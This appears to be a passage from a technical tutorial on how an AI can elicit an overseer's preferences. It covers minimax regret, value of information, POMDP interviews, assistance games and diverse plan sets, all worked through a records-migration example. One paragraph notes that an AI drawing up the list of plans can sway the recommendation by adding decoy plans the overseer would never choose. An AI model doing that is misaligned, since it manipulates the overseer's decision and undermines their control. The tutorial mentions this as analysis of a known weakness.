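The product experiments had similar results. Boutilier and colleagues' car-rental problem had almost 62 billion possible combinations of options and 150 unknown utilities. Before any questions, the minimax regret was about 18 percent of the value of the best car. The current solution strategy reduced it to less than 2 percent after 80 questions and to almost zero after 160. In a house-buying problem with 100 unknown utilities, the same strategy reduced minimax regret from 40 percent to less than 5 percent in about 120 questions. The halve largest gap strategy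 did poorly in both problems because it asked about combinations of options that no available product had.

Even 80 questions is a lot to ask somebody who is renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this, but they deliberately chose large problems and consider 160 questions reasonable when the stakes are high. In their experiments, a computer drew a utility function at random and used it to answer every question correctly. The results therefore measure how efficiently the rules use correct answers, but people would give some wrong ones.

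### Questions that leave regret unchanged

Both rules would choose a poor first question for the company's overseer. Privacy has the widest range, 3 compared with 1.5 for reliability, so the halve-largest-gap rule selects "Is P at least 1.5?"

The current solution strategy selects the same question. The current plan, B, and the adversary's plan, A, both score 6 for privacy, which gives 6 × 3 = 18. The higher of their reliability scores is 7, which gives 7 × 1.5 = 10.5. The strategy therefore asks about privacy, even though the overseer's answer cannot affect the choice between A and B because their privacy scores are equal. The maximum regret stays at 1.5 whether the overseer says yes or no.

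The mistake arises because the current solution weighs each plan separately. Privacy contributes a lot to the value of both A and B but nothing to the difference between them. A rule that scored the difference would give privacy zero and reliability (7 − 4) × 1.5 = 4.5, and would avoid the mistake.

After the wasted question, the range of P has halved and privacy's score has dropped to 9, so the current solution rule next selects a question about reliability: is R at least 1.25, the midpoint of its range? If so, B is necessarily optimal; otherwise R is between 0.5 and 1.25, and either plan could still be best. The overseer could have determined the best plan at the start by saying whether R is at least 1, but neither rule would suggest that question, because 1 is not the midpoint.

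One can find the better question by working out the minimax regret that would remain after each possible answer. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, did this for problems with a list of options and showed that a computer can find the best bound quickly, even though a bound can be any number in the range. They compared three ways of scoring a question:

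- *Maximin improvement* counts the reduction in minimax regret after the less helpful answer.
- *Maximum average improvement* takes the average reduction over the two answers.
- *Maximum expected improvement* also takes an average, but gives more weight to the answer that is more likely.

In the records example, all three would select "Is R at least 1?" Either answer reduces the minimax regret from 1.5 to zero, and no question about another bound on R or P guarantees this.

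On harder problems, the three methods performed very differently. Wang and Boutilier simulated a bidder who could place a low, medium or high bid in each of three simultaneous auctions, giving 27 possible decisions. They measured utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and ran each method 40 times. With maximum expected improvement, the average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions. With maximum average improvement, it was still 0.18 after 40 questions. No run with maximin improvement went beyond five questions, when the average was 0.8.

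Maximin improvement gets stuck because it requires both answers to be useful. For any yes-or-no question, one of the answers is consistent with the reward function that the adversary chose, so that answer leaves the current plan's maximum regret unchanged. The minimax regret can then fall only if some other plan becomes a better choice. This happens when the overseer says that R is less than 1, since the company can switch from B to A. But in a larger problem, there may be no single question that lowers the minimax regret whichever answer the overseer gives, even when two or three questions together would lower it a lot.

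Averaging avoids this problem but can select a question whose answer is already known, such as "Is R at least 2?" when R cannot be higher than 2. A yes would be very informative, but the overseer is certain to say no, and the program would keep selecting the same question. Maximum expected improvement avoids this by accounting for how likely each answer is.

To do so, it needs a probability distribution over what the overseer might want. Wang and Boutilier use the distribution only to choose questions, and still judge decisions by their maximum regret. If the distribution is wrong, the program may ask more questions than necessary, but the limit on the loss still holds. In their tests on choosing flights, the program found the best option within four questions in every run when given a rough but reasonable distribution. A distribution that treated all utilities as equally likely was less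 accurate, but regret still fell quickly. Fully Bayesian methods also use probabilities to choose the plan.

All of these methods look only one question ahead. A question that seems useless alone may be the first of a pair whose answers together settle the choice, and finding such pairs takes much more computation.

### The cost of the calculation

The program has to recalculate the minimax regret after every answer, while the overseer waits. In the car-rental problem, the current-solution strategy took up to 83 seconds per question on average. When Boutilier and colleagues stopped the calculation after five seconds and used the best solution found by then, the questions were almost as effective.

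They also tried a shortcut that does not require the minimax regret. It finds the option with the highest possible value and the option with the highest guaranteed value, then asks about the widest range in either. This took about a tenth of a second per question and worked nearly as well as the current solution strategy. In the records example, though, it would also begin with privacy, which has the widest range in both plans.

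Minimax regret is harder to compute for policies because the adversary has to choose a reward function and a rival policy together. Multiplying one unknown by another means the subproblem is no longer a linear program. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier solved it as a *mixed-integer program*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here the ones that record which action the rival policy takes in each state. Such programs can take a very long time to solve. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

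Their 2010 method relies on the adversary always choosing a policy that is best under some feasible reward function. These papers call such policies *nondominated*. Given a list of them, the method can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per policy. In tests on small random problems, this took about a tenth of the time.

The planner can also ignore policies that are not optimal under any feasible reward function. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) points out that a policy that chooses at random among several others never needs to include one of these, because some possibly optimal policy would do better.

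The difficulty is making the list. In problems with 64 states, the average number of possibly optimal policies grew quickly with the number of unknown reward parameters:

| Unknown reward parameters | Possibly optimal policies | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. With two reward parameters, going from 4 states to 64 increased the average number of policies only from about 3 to 11. This is a strong reason to describe rewards with few parameters wherever possible. Regan and Boutilier developed exact and approximate versions of the minimax calculation for rewards that are sums of independent parts.

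An incomplete list is often good enough. Regan and Boutilier prove that if the best policy on the list is at most ε points worse than the best policy overall under every feasible reward function, then the policy chosen using the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the lowest possible. For problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, a list of 500 policies gave a minimax regret within 2 percent of the correct figure. Making this list took nearly two hours, but that can be done before the interview starts. Each calculation during the interview then took less than half a second.

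The overseer's answers also shorten the list, because every answer rules out some reward functions and the policies that were best only under those. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, use this to improve the list during the interview. While the program waits for an answer, it removes policies that can no longer be best and adds new ones where the list is least accurate.

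They tested this on a system that helps people with dementia complete everyday tasks such as washing their hands. At each of 14 steps, the system can wait, give a prompt or call a caregiver. Stronger prompts are more likely to work but leave the person less independence, and only someone who knows the person can say how much that matters. The reward function had 12 unknown parameters. The program started with a list of fewer than 5 percent of the possibly optimal policies and had ten seconds to revise it after each question. With simulated answers, it found the best policy after about 60 questions, or five per parameter. When the program kept the original list, progress stopped after about 40 questions, with 18 percent of the initial regret remaining.

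Another approach is to ask questions during planning. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini adapt value iteration, a standard planning method that improves its estimates of each state's value step by step. While the method runs, a human tutor compares sequences of rewards. The tutor never has to judge whether a reward is above some number, so these comparisons may be easier than bound questions.

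### Ignoring how likely each reward function is

Minimax regret gives an unlikely reward function as much influence as a likely one. Suppose that, judging by similar companies, there is a 90 percent chance that R is 0.6 and a 10 percent chance that it is 2. A is better by 1.2 points in the likely case, and B is better by 3 in the unlikely one. Minimax regret picks B, even though the expected loss from choosing B is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points and the expected loss from choosing A is only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

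The main Bayesian objection to the rule is that a person who is uncertain should estimate how likely each possibility is and use those estimates. Bayesians argue that a rule that doesn't use such estimates will often be too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues discuss this objection at length.

They reply that the probabilities are often hard to obtain. People's utility functions are complicated, and a distribution that covers a wide range of users is difficult to construct and to calculate with. Upper and lower bounds are usually much easier to find. A limit on regret also holds whatever the probabilities are. The company can't lose more than 1.5 points from B, so its expected loss can't be more than that either. A plan that is good on average has no such limit, and it may be a bad plan for an unusual user. Boutilier and colleagues mention business clients who objected to automated purchasing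 advice for this reason. The clients did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the chance of doing so was small.

They also reply that the caution matters less when the program can ask questions. If a few answers reduce the maximum regret almost to zero, the recommended plan is nearly the best one, and probabilities could hardly improve on it. The experiments support this, but only where the overseer has time to answer and answers correctly. If the company has to choose after one or two questions, using probabilities could noticeably improve the choice.

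Minimax regret also depends on assumptions, such as the range of each weight. The overseer said that R was at most 2. If they had said 1.4, A's maximum regret would have been 1.2 and the rule would have picked A. People may give little thought to the ends of a range because they consider such values unlikely, but those values decide the result. If the true weights lie outside the range, the limit on the loss no longer holds.

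Adding a plan to the list can also change the recommendation, even if the plan is bad. Suppose the AI proposes plan G, which scores 10 for speed, 4 for reliability and 4 for privacy. At R = 0.5 and P = 0, G beats B by 3.5 points, so B's maximum regret rises from 1.5 to 3.5, while A's stays at 3. G's own maximum regret is 7, so the rule doesn't recommend it, but adding it changes the recommendation from B to A. Boutilier and colleagues list this among the known difficulties with minimax regret, which violates the principle that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice. An AI that draws up the list can therefore influence the decision by adding plans that the overseer will never pick.

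The unit of measurement can also change which plan the rule picks. Doubling all the weights never changes which plan is best, but minimax regret compares losses under different reward functions, so the unit has to mean the same thing in each. The example measures losses in points of speed. In points of reliability, A's largest loss is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and B's is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3, so the rule would pick A instead of B. The overseer should therefore choose a unit whose importance they are sure of. Money is a common choice for products, where utility can stand for what a customer is willing to pay. Once an answer has reduced the maximum regret to zero, the unit no longer matters, because a loss of zero is zero in either unit.

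## Asking the question with the highest expected value

Minimax regret uses only the range of each weight. If the company also has some idea of which weights are likely, perhaps from similar companies, it can define a probability distribution p(r) over the reward functions in the feasible set. Bayesian methods use this distribution to choose a plan and the next question.

For the records example, suppose that R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, that P is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3, and that knowing one weight gives no clue about the other. When the overseer answers a question, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

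p(r | answer) = Pr(answer | r) × p(r) ÷ Pr(answer)

The term Pr(answer | r) is the *response model*, the assumed probability that an overseer with reward function r would give this answer. If the overseer always answers correctly, this probability is 1 for reward functions that fit the answer and 0 for the rest. The update then removes the reward functions that don't fit from the feasible set and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. If the response model allows for wrong answers, an answer makes some reward functions less likely without ruling them out.

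The company then picks the plan with the highest expected value. Since a plan's value is a weighted sum, the company only needs to put the average weights into the formula. With R = 1.25 and P = 1.5, A is worth 22 points, B 22.75, C 18 and D 18.75, so B is the best choice if the company has to decide now.

Averaging over reward functions has the same problem with units as minimax regret, because a point has to mean the same thing under each function. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that readers bothered by it think of utility as money.

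### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question q is the expected value of the best plan after the answer, minus the expected value of the best plan now:

VOI(q) = Σ Pr(answer) × maxₓ E[V(x) | answer] − maxₓ E[V(x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers. For example, the overseer will answer yes to "Is R at least 1?" with probability 2/3, because two-thirds of R's range lies above 1. After a yes, the average of R is 1.5, which makes B the best plan at 24.5 points. After a no, the average is 0.75, and A is best at 20 points. The company can therefore expect 2/3 × 24.5 + 1/3 × 20 = 23 points if it asks first, compared with 22.75 if it doesn't, so the question is worth 0.25 points.

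This value can never be negative if the answer is true and costs nothing, because the company can still choose B whatever the overseer says. B's value rises to 24.5 after a yes and falls to 19.25 after a no, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 22.75. Keeping B regardless of the answer therefore has the same expected value as not asking, and switching when the answer favours another plan can only raise it.

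By the same reasoning, if B remains the best plan after every possible answer to a question, the company would choose B without asking, so the value of information is zero however much the answer reveals about the overseer's preferences.

Every question takes some of the overseer's time and attention, so the company should ask only while the best question is worth more than the effort of answering it. If the effort per question is equivalent to losing 0.2 points, the company should ask whether R is at least 1, for a net gain of 0.05. If it is equivalent to losing 0.3, the company should choose B straight away. Someone has to express the effort in the same points as the plans, which is itself a judgement about the overseer's preferences.

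Chajewska, Koller and Parr, whose medical program the first section introduced, point out that a question is harder when the person is nearly indifferent between the two options, and easier when it concerns the same outcome as the previous question. They suggest subtracting a penalty for this difficulty from each question's value.

### Why the most informative question may be the wrong one

Many programs choose questions by *information gain* instead, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. When the overseer always answers correctly, the information gain of a yes-or-no question depends only on the probability p of a yes:

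gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. For three questions about the records, the two measures give:

| Question | Chance of a yes | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is R at least 1? | 2/3 | 0.918 bits | 0.25 |
| Is R at least 1.25? | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.1875 |
| Is P at least 1.5? | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |

Information gain scores the last two questions equally, although only one of them is useful, and it ranks both above the question that would settle the choice. Halving the range of P always yields another bit, so a program that maximised information gain could keep asking about privacy indefinitely and never find out whether A is better than B.

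"Is R at least 1.25?" is worth less than "Is R at least 1?" because a no leaves some doubt. The company would switch to A, which is then ahead by 0.375 points on average, but R could still be between 1 and 1.25, where B is better. For a general bound t between 0.5 and 1.5, the question "Is R at least t?" is worth

(t − 0.5) × (1.5 − t)

which is highest at t = 1, where A and B are equally good. If t is above 1.5, the question is worth nothing, because B stays ahead on average even after a no.

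In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have language models estimate the value of information. They reject information gain on the same grounds, and add that programs relying on it usually keep asking until they reach a fixed number of questions or a set level of confidence, regardless of how much each question burdens the user.

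One advantage of information gain is that it doesn't depend on the list of plans. Suppose the AI adds plan F from earlier, which scores 4 for speed, 4 for reliability and 9 for privacy. F is worth 22.5 on average, just behind B. If the overseer says that P is at least 1.5, F leads B by 2 points, so the privacy question is now worth a full point and is the best of the three questions. An overseer who expects many more plans, or who wants to use the same reward function for later decisions, may have reason to answer questions that don't yet affect the choice of plan.

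### Prenatal testing

In the medical program of Chajewska and colleagues, the answer to each standard-gamble question shows whether a woman's utility for one outcome is above or below p, the gamble's chance of the best outcome. Although p can be any number between 0 and 1, Chajewska and her colleagues proved that the program needs to consider only a few of the possible questions. If all the other utilities stay at their averages, each medical strategy's expected value is a straight line in the utility the question is about. The most valuable p is always at a point where two of these lines cross, as A's and B's do at R = 1. If two lines are parallel, as A's and B's are for P, no question about that number helps to choose between those strategies.

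The number of strategies to compare is also manageable. A *decision tree* lists every sequence of choices and chance events, and the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with its size. But Chajewska and her colleagues showed that when only one utility varies, the number of strategies that are best for some value of that utility is at most the number of nodes in the tree.

Their program stops asking questions once the expected loss falls to a threshold, instead of weighing each question's value against the effort of answering it. It estimates the loss by drawing utility functions at random, finding the best strategy for each, and averaging how much better that strategy is than the current recommendation. The expected loss is also the value of knowing the utility function perfectly, so no series of questions can be worth more. In the records example, B's expected loss is 0.25 points,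 much less than its maximum regret of 1.5. Asking whether R is at least 1 reduces the expected loss to zero.

The test data were 51 utility functions that researchers had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. Chajewska and her colleagues estimated the program's starting distribution from four-fifths of the women and treated the rest as new patients, whose recorded utilities supplied the answers. They repeated the test for every possible age of the mother, because the risk of a chromosomal abnormality rises with age. The results were:

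| Threshold for stopping | Average number of questions, by age | Most questions for any woman | Average loss, by age | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3 to 3.9 | 16 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9 to 9.0 | 16 | 0.001 to 0.015 | 0.087 |

Losses are on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A handful of questions is very few for a model with 108 outcomes. The questions were also relatively easy, because the value of p that the program asked about was usually well away from the woman's point of indifference. The distance was 0.41 for the first question and averaged 0.21 over the first 20. The program tended to overestimate how much a woman would lose, so it was more likely to ask one question too many than to stop too soon.

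The largest loss in the table resulted from relying on averages. With the looser threshold, at least one woman received a recommendation 0.28 worse than the best one for her, even though the average loss was small. A limit on maximum regret would have prevented this but required more questions. The database was too small for the program to learn how one utility relates to another, so the tests treated them as independent. That probably made the program less efficient, since a woman's feelings about one outcome involving Down's syndrome are likely to be a good guide to her feelings about another.

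### Questions that help only in combination

Chajewska and her colleagues' program values each question as though the company, or the patient, had to decide immediately after the answer. Boutilier constructed an example in which such a program asks nothing, although a few questions would improve the decision more than enough to justify the trouble of asking them.

There are six uncertain outcomes, arranged in a circle, and a safe seventh with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the circle, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the pair the user loves. One decision guarantees the safe outcome, and each of the other six gives an even chance of either of two neighbouring outcomes.

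With no questions, the safe decision is worth 0.75 on average and each gamble is worth 0.35. Suppose the program asks whether the user loves the sixth outcome, and the user says yes. The other favourite must be the fifth or the first. If the program gambles on the fifth and sixth, it is equally likely to have both favourites, worth 0.95, or only one, worth 0.5. The average is 0.725, so the safe decision is still better. If the user says no, the gambles are worth even less. Neither answer would change the decision, so the question's value is zero.

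If the program then asks about the fifth outcome, though, it can identify the pair and choose a gamble worth 0.95. It can always find the pair with two or three questions, for a gain of 0.2. Boutilier subtracted 0.02 for each question, which reduces the gain by at most 0.06, or slightly more than 0.05 on average. This arithmetic leaves out the 3 percent chance of a wrong answer that his version included.

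To avoid the mistake, Boutilier treated the whole interview as a single planning problem, a *partially observable Markov decision process* or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process the planner knows the current state. In a POMDP the state is hidden, and the planner has to act on a probability distribution over the states, updating it as clues arrive. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The program has two kinds of action: it can ask a question, which costs something and provides a clue, or it can make a decision, which ends the process. If W(p) is the most that the program can expect to achieve from the distribution p, then W(p) is the larger of these two quantities:

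- deciding now: maxₓ E[V(x)]
- asking the best question: max over q of [ γ × Σ Pr(answer) × W(p after the answer) − cost(q) ]

As before, γ discounts later rewards. W appears again inside the second quantity, so the value of a question includes the value of any further questions the program might ask. One-step lookahead replaces that inner W with the value of deciding immediately, which is why it misses the first of two useful questions.

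The full calculation is much harder because the program has to estimate W for every distribution it might reach, and there are infinitely many. Boutilier approximated W with quadratic functions, which he fitted in advance so that the user would not have to wait. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the fitting took about three hours on a computer of the time, and choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose. The program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, sometimes about a utility it had already estimated well enough. He described the results as preliminary.

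One-step lookahead may be good enough for choosing among four plans, but an AI that finds no single question worth asking should not conclude that it has nothing to learn. It can check the expected loss, which in Boutilier's example is 0.2 before any questions, ten times the penalty for asking one. A program that stopped there could at least report that a better decision might exist.

### Deciding when to interrupt

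A robot already at work also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) used the value of information to make this decision. Their robot asks its user to compare two actions it could take at that moment, such as changing lanes or slowing down.

Before the robot starts work, it practises a range of tasks with different reward functions. For each task it learns a *Q-function*, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state and then continuing as well as possible. At work, the robot isn't told which task the user has in mind, so it keeps a probability for each. At every step it calculates the value of information from asking the user to compare various pairs of actions. If the highest value exceeds a threshold, it asks about that pair. Otherwise it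 takes the action with the highest average Q-value. Its model of the user's responses treats mistakes as more likely when two actions are close in value.

The calculation is too pessimistic about questions, because it assumes that the robot will never be able to ask another one, and too optimistic about acting, because each Q-function assumes that the robot will know the task from then on. Myers and his colleagues argue that these errors may partly cancel out. If the tasks call for different actions later, the robot will probably find a question worth asking then, so the optimistic estimate may not be far wrong.

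The value-of-information method was compared with two alternatives in a simulation of driving on a crowded highway, where users differed in their preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. One alternative asked questions at random moments. The other asked when the robot was most uncertain about the value of its best action, which is similar to using information gain. The robot that used the value of information scored higher than both and asked fewer questions. Human drivers in a follow-up study preferred its questions and its performance. The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to push an object to a place the user chose.

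Myers and colleagues set the threshold in these experiments by adjusting it until the robot asked about as many questions as they wanted, rather than by measuring the burden of interrupting somebody. This is practical when nobody can say how many points a minute of the user's attention is worth, but it means the robot's stopping point is no longer optimal under the rule.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant can ask a question, carry out part of a task, or wait and watch, and it compares these options by the total reward it expects from each. An ordinary action can therefore be worth taking partly for what it reveals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and by Hadfield-Menell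 and colleagues in 2016, who named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that an assistance game becomes a POMDP once the human's policy is fixed, that is, once we know how a person with each possible reward function would behave. Boutilier's interview is the special case in which the only actions are questions and a final decision. Shah and his colleagues compared this kind of assistant with an agent that first learns a reward function and then acts on it, and argued that combining the two stages has several advantages.

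An assistant that can ask questions at any time can ask only those that have become relevant. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a disk will fail during the company's move. If it does, knowing whether the overseer would rather pause or continue is worth 1 point. Asking a question subtracts 0.2 points. An assistant that must ask all its questions before it starts shouldn't ask this one, because the expected gain is only 0.1 points. An assistant that can ask at any time waits to see whether the disk fails. Nine times out of ten it doesn't need to ask, and its expected net gain is 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 points.

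The assistant can also make progress before choosing a plan. If A and B both begin with a test copy of the records, it can make the copy before it knows which plan is better. If the overseer will check in the next morning anyway, a question then might be no trouble. In that case, asking today would gain 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 points, while working on the copy and asking tomorrow would gain the full 0.25, as long as the copy doesn't commit the company to either plan.

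*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a version of the game in which the agent learns nothing about the reward function until some later time, when it learns the whole function. Until then, it can only keep its options open, so it does best by reaching states from which it could do well under many of the reward functions it considers possible, giving more weight to the likely ones.

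If the overseer can correct the AI after it acts, the AI may not need to ask even a well-timed question. Suppose the AI announces B and starts on the test copy, and the overseer objects only if R is below 1. If each objection loses 0.3 and the chance of one is 1/3, the expected loss is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 lost by asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. Acting has the higher value only if the overseer notices the problem while there is still time to change plans.

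### Solving the game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

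With proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because early in training it had so little information about the design that most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games such as chess and Go, and separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts what the human will do next and which actions will earn a reward, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose among possible sequences of actions.

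Laidlaw and his colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated human, trained to imitate human players, on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

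The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate human behaviour, and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so it could not ask questions in words and learned by watching the player. Once the player had marked the outline, it dug out the foundation, which required little knowledge of the rest of the design. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This kind of help is attractive to an overseer when a mistake affects only one block, but a company could hardly let an AI learn the value of privacy by publishing a few records to see how people react.

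### What the assistant has to assume about the human

AssistanceZero works well with people only if its model of them is realistic. A human's action is evidence about their preferences only if they would have acted differently had they wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's updated beliefs therefore depend on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it observes. For example, an overseer spending a morning checking backups suggests a high value of R only if an overseer with a low R would have spent it differently. Laidlaw and his colleagues tried several models of humans, and the one that combined imitation of human players with planning produced the best assistants.

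A different approach is to prove that the human and the assistant can learn to work together. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game with many rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The human's actions have to communicate their preference, but the two players start without having agreed on what any action means.

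There are too many combinations of strategies to try them all. Ten possible preferences, three human actions and four responses give 3¹⁰ × 4³, or nearly 3.8 million, and the number grows exponentially. Ananthakrishnan and her colleagues found efficient algorithms for both players. Over enough rounds, these algorithms guarantee the pair an average of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The players learn faster if they share a random code in advance.

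The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The human must know their own preference in every round and follow a learning algorithm that the researchers prescribe. Preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this condition. The assistant also sees the reward after each round. The company's AI would have no such reward to learn from, because the overseer cannot write down the reward function and the company will move its records only once.

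People may also be unsure of their own preferences until they have seen some results. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who doesn't know the reward function at first and learns it by trying options and seeing the results. An assistant that treats this person's early choices as nearly optimal will mistake experiments for preferences. If the company's overseer picks A for a small batch of records to see how it goes, the AI should not take this as evidence that R is below 1.

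## Generating candidate plans and learning the difference between them

So far the AI has asked about plans it had already made. But a company could move its records in thousands of ways, and the AI can't work out every one in detail or expect the overseer to compare them all. It needs a short list that includes the best plan for the overseer, or one nearly as good, and it must make that list before it knows exactly what the overseer wants.

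### Where the candidates come from

In *Thompson sampling*, the AI draws a reward function at random from its current beliefs about the reward, finds the best plan for it, adds that plan to the list and repeats. If R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, a third of the draws lead to A and the rest to B. C and D never make the list because they are never best.

A few draws may not be enough. With five, there is a 14 percent chance that all of them lead to the same plan, leaving the overseer nothing to compare. Each draw also requires the AI to solve a planning problem, which can take hours when the plan is a policy for a complicated environment.

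The AI could instead keep every plan that might be best. Regan and Boutilier did this for minimax regret, but computing the list became very slow as the number of unknown reward parameters grew. The *Pareto set* is a looser list, which leaves out a plan only if some other plan is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. For the company, the Pareto set is A, B and D. D stays because it has the highest privacy score, although A is better than D under all the weights the overseer allows. *Planning with partial preference models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2009) describes the Pareto set as the most common choice when the trade-offs are unknown, but notes that finding all of it takes a lot of computation for many problems.

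Some planners limit the list more directly. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* (2023) distinguishes planners that limit the number of plans, their quality or their diversity. If the AI ranks plans by a single guess at the weights, a list of the k best can fill up with near-copies of one plan. At the average weights, B is worth 22.75 points and A is worth 22. Suppose the AI also finds a slightly slower version of B, worth 22.65 points. This version takes A's place on a list of two, and the overseer has to choose between two versions of the same plan.

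### Measuring the variety of a list

In *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (2012), Nguyen and colleagues look for a small set of plans that is most likely to include one the user wants. They prefer a small set because each plan takes time to compute and users may not be able to inspect a long list properly.

If the AI knows nothing about the user's preferences, it can at least make the plans different from each other. One measure of the distance between two plans is the share of their actions that they don't have in common:

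distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) ÷ (number of actions in either plan)

If two plans have three actions each and share two of them, their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues also measure distance by the states the plans pass through, or by their *causal links*, which record how one action makes another possible. In one of their examples, two plans share no actions, so their distance by actions is 1, but their distance by states is only 0.5. The diversity of a set can be the smallest, largest or average distance between its plans.

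The method assumes that users are more likely to prefer one of two plans if the plans are built differently. To illustrate why this would help, Nguyen and colleagues use an example of five plans, with two at the top level of preference, two in the middle and one at the bottom. If the AI randomly picks two plans from the same level, it has a 1/2 chance of including a top plan, compared with 3/4 if it picks from different levels.

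This assumption could easily fail for the records. Copying the files in a different order with different software would change most of the actions but perhaps none of the scores. Adding a single action, such as giving a contractor access to customer files, could change the privacy score a lot. Counting actions is therefore a last resort for an AI that has no information about what matters to the overseer.

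If the AI has a probability distribution over the weights, Nguyen and colleagues use a more relevant measure, the *integrated preference function*. For each possible set of weights, it takes the value of the best plan in the set, then averages these values. They define it for costs, where lower is better. For values, it is:

value of set S = E[ max V(x) over the plans x in S ]

A set of plans is worth what the overseer can expect to get by choosing freely from it. A and B together are worth 23 points, compared with 22.75 for B alone. Adding C, D or the slower copy of B would not increase this value, because the overseer would never choose any of them.

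*Multiple Plans are Better than One* offers varied plans for another reason: the planner's objective may capture only part of what the person wants. Its method looks for a small, diverse set of plans that are all nearly optimal for the known objective. For example, two plans might score about the same on speed, reliability and privacy, but only one might require staff to work at weekends. The overseer could take that into account even though the AI's objective doesn't include it.

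### The best list is also the best question

An AI can show an overseer a set of plans to recommend good ones or to learn what the overseer prefers. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that, under very general assumptions, the AI doesn't have to compromise between these goals. If it asks "Which of these do you prefer?" and looks only one question ahead, the set with the highest value of information is also the best set to recommend.

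In the records example, the best pair to recommend is A and B. Asking the overseer to choose between them is worth 0.25 points, the same as asking "Is R at least 1?" The AI doesn't have to calculate that bound, because the overseer's preference between A and B changes at R = 1.

If the overseer always answers correctly, asking them to pick a plan from a set can't be worth more than recommending the best set of the same size. Asking about a set is worth at least as much as recommending it, because the company can follow whichever plan the overseer picks. It can be worth more only if some answer would lead the company to follow a different plan. But the AI could then recommend the plans the company would follow after each answer, and an overseer choosing freely from this new set would do at least as well as the company would have done by asking about the old one.

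This result also makes the best question easier to find, because the value of a set is *submodular*: the more plans a set already contains, the less a new one adds. Suppose the list also includes plan F, with its privacy score of 9. The AI can build a set one plan at a time, always adding the plan that raises the set's value most:

| Set | Expected value of the overseer's choice |
|---|---|
| B | 22.75 |
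| B and F | 23.85 |
| B, F and A | 23.94 |

Adding A to a set that contains only B gains 0.25 points, but the gain falls to 0.10 if the set also contains F. Comparing B with F is worth 1.10 points, and asking whether P is at least 1.5 is worth 1.

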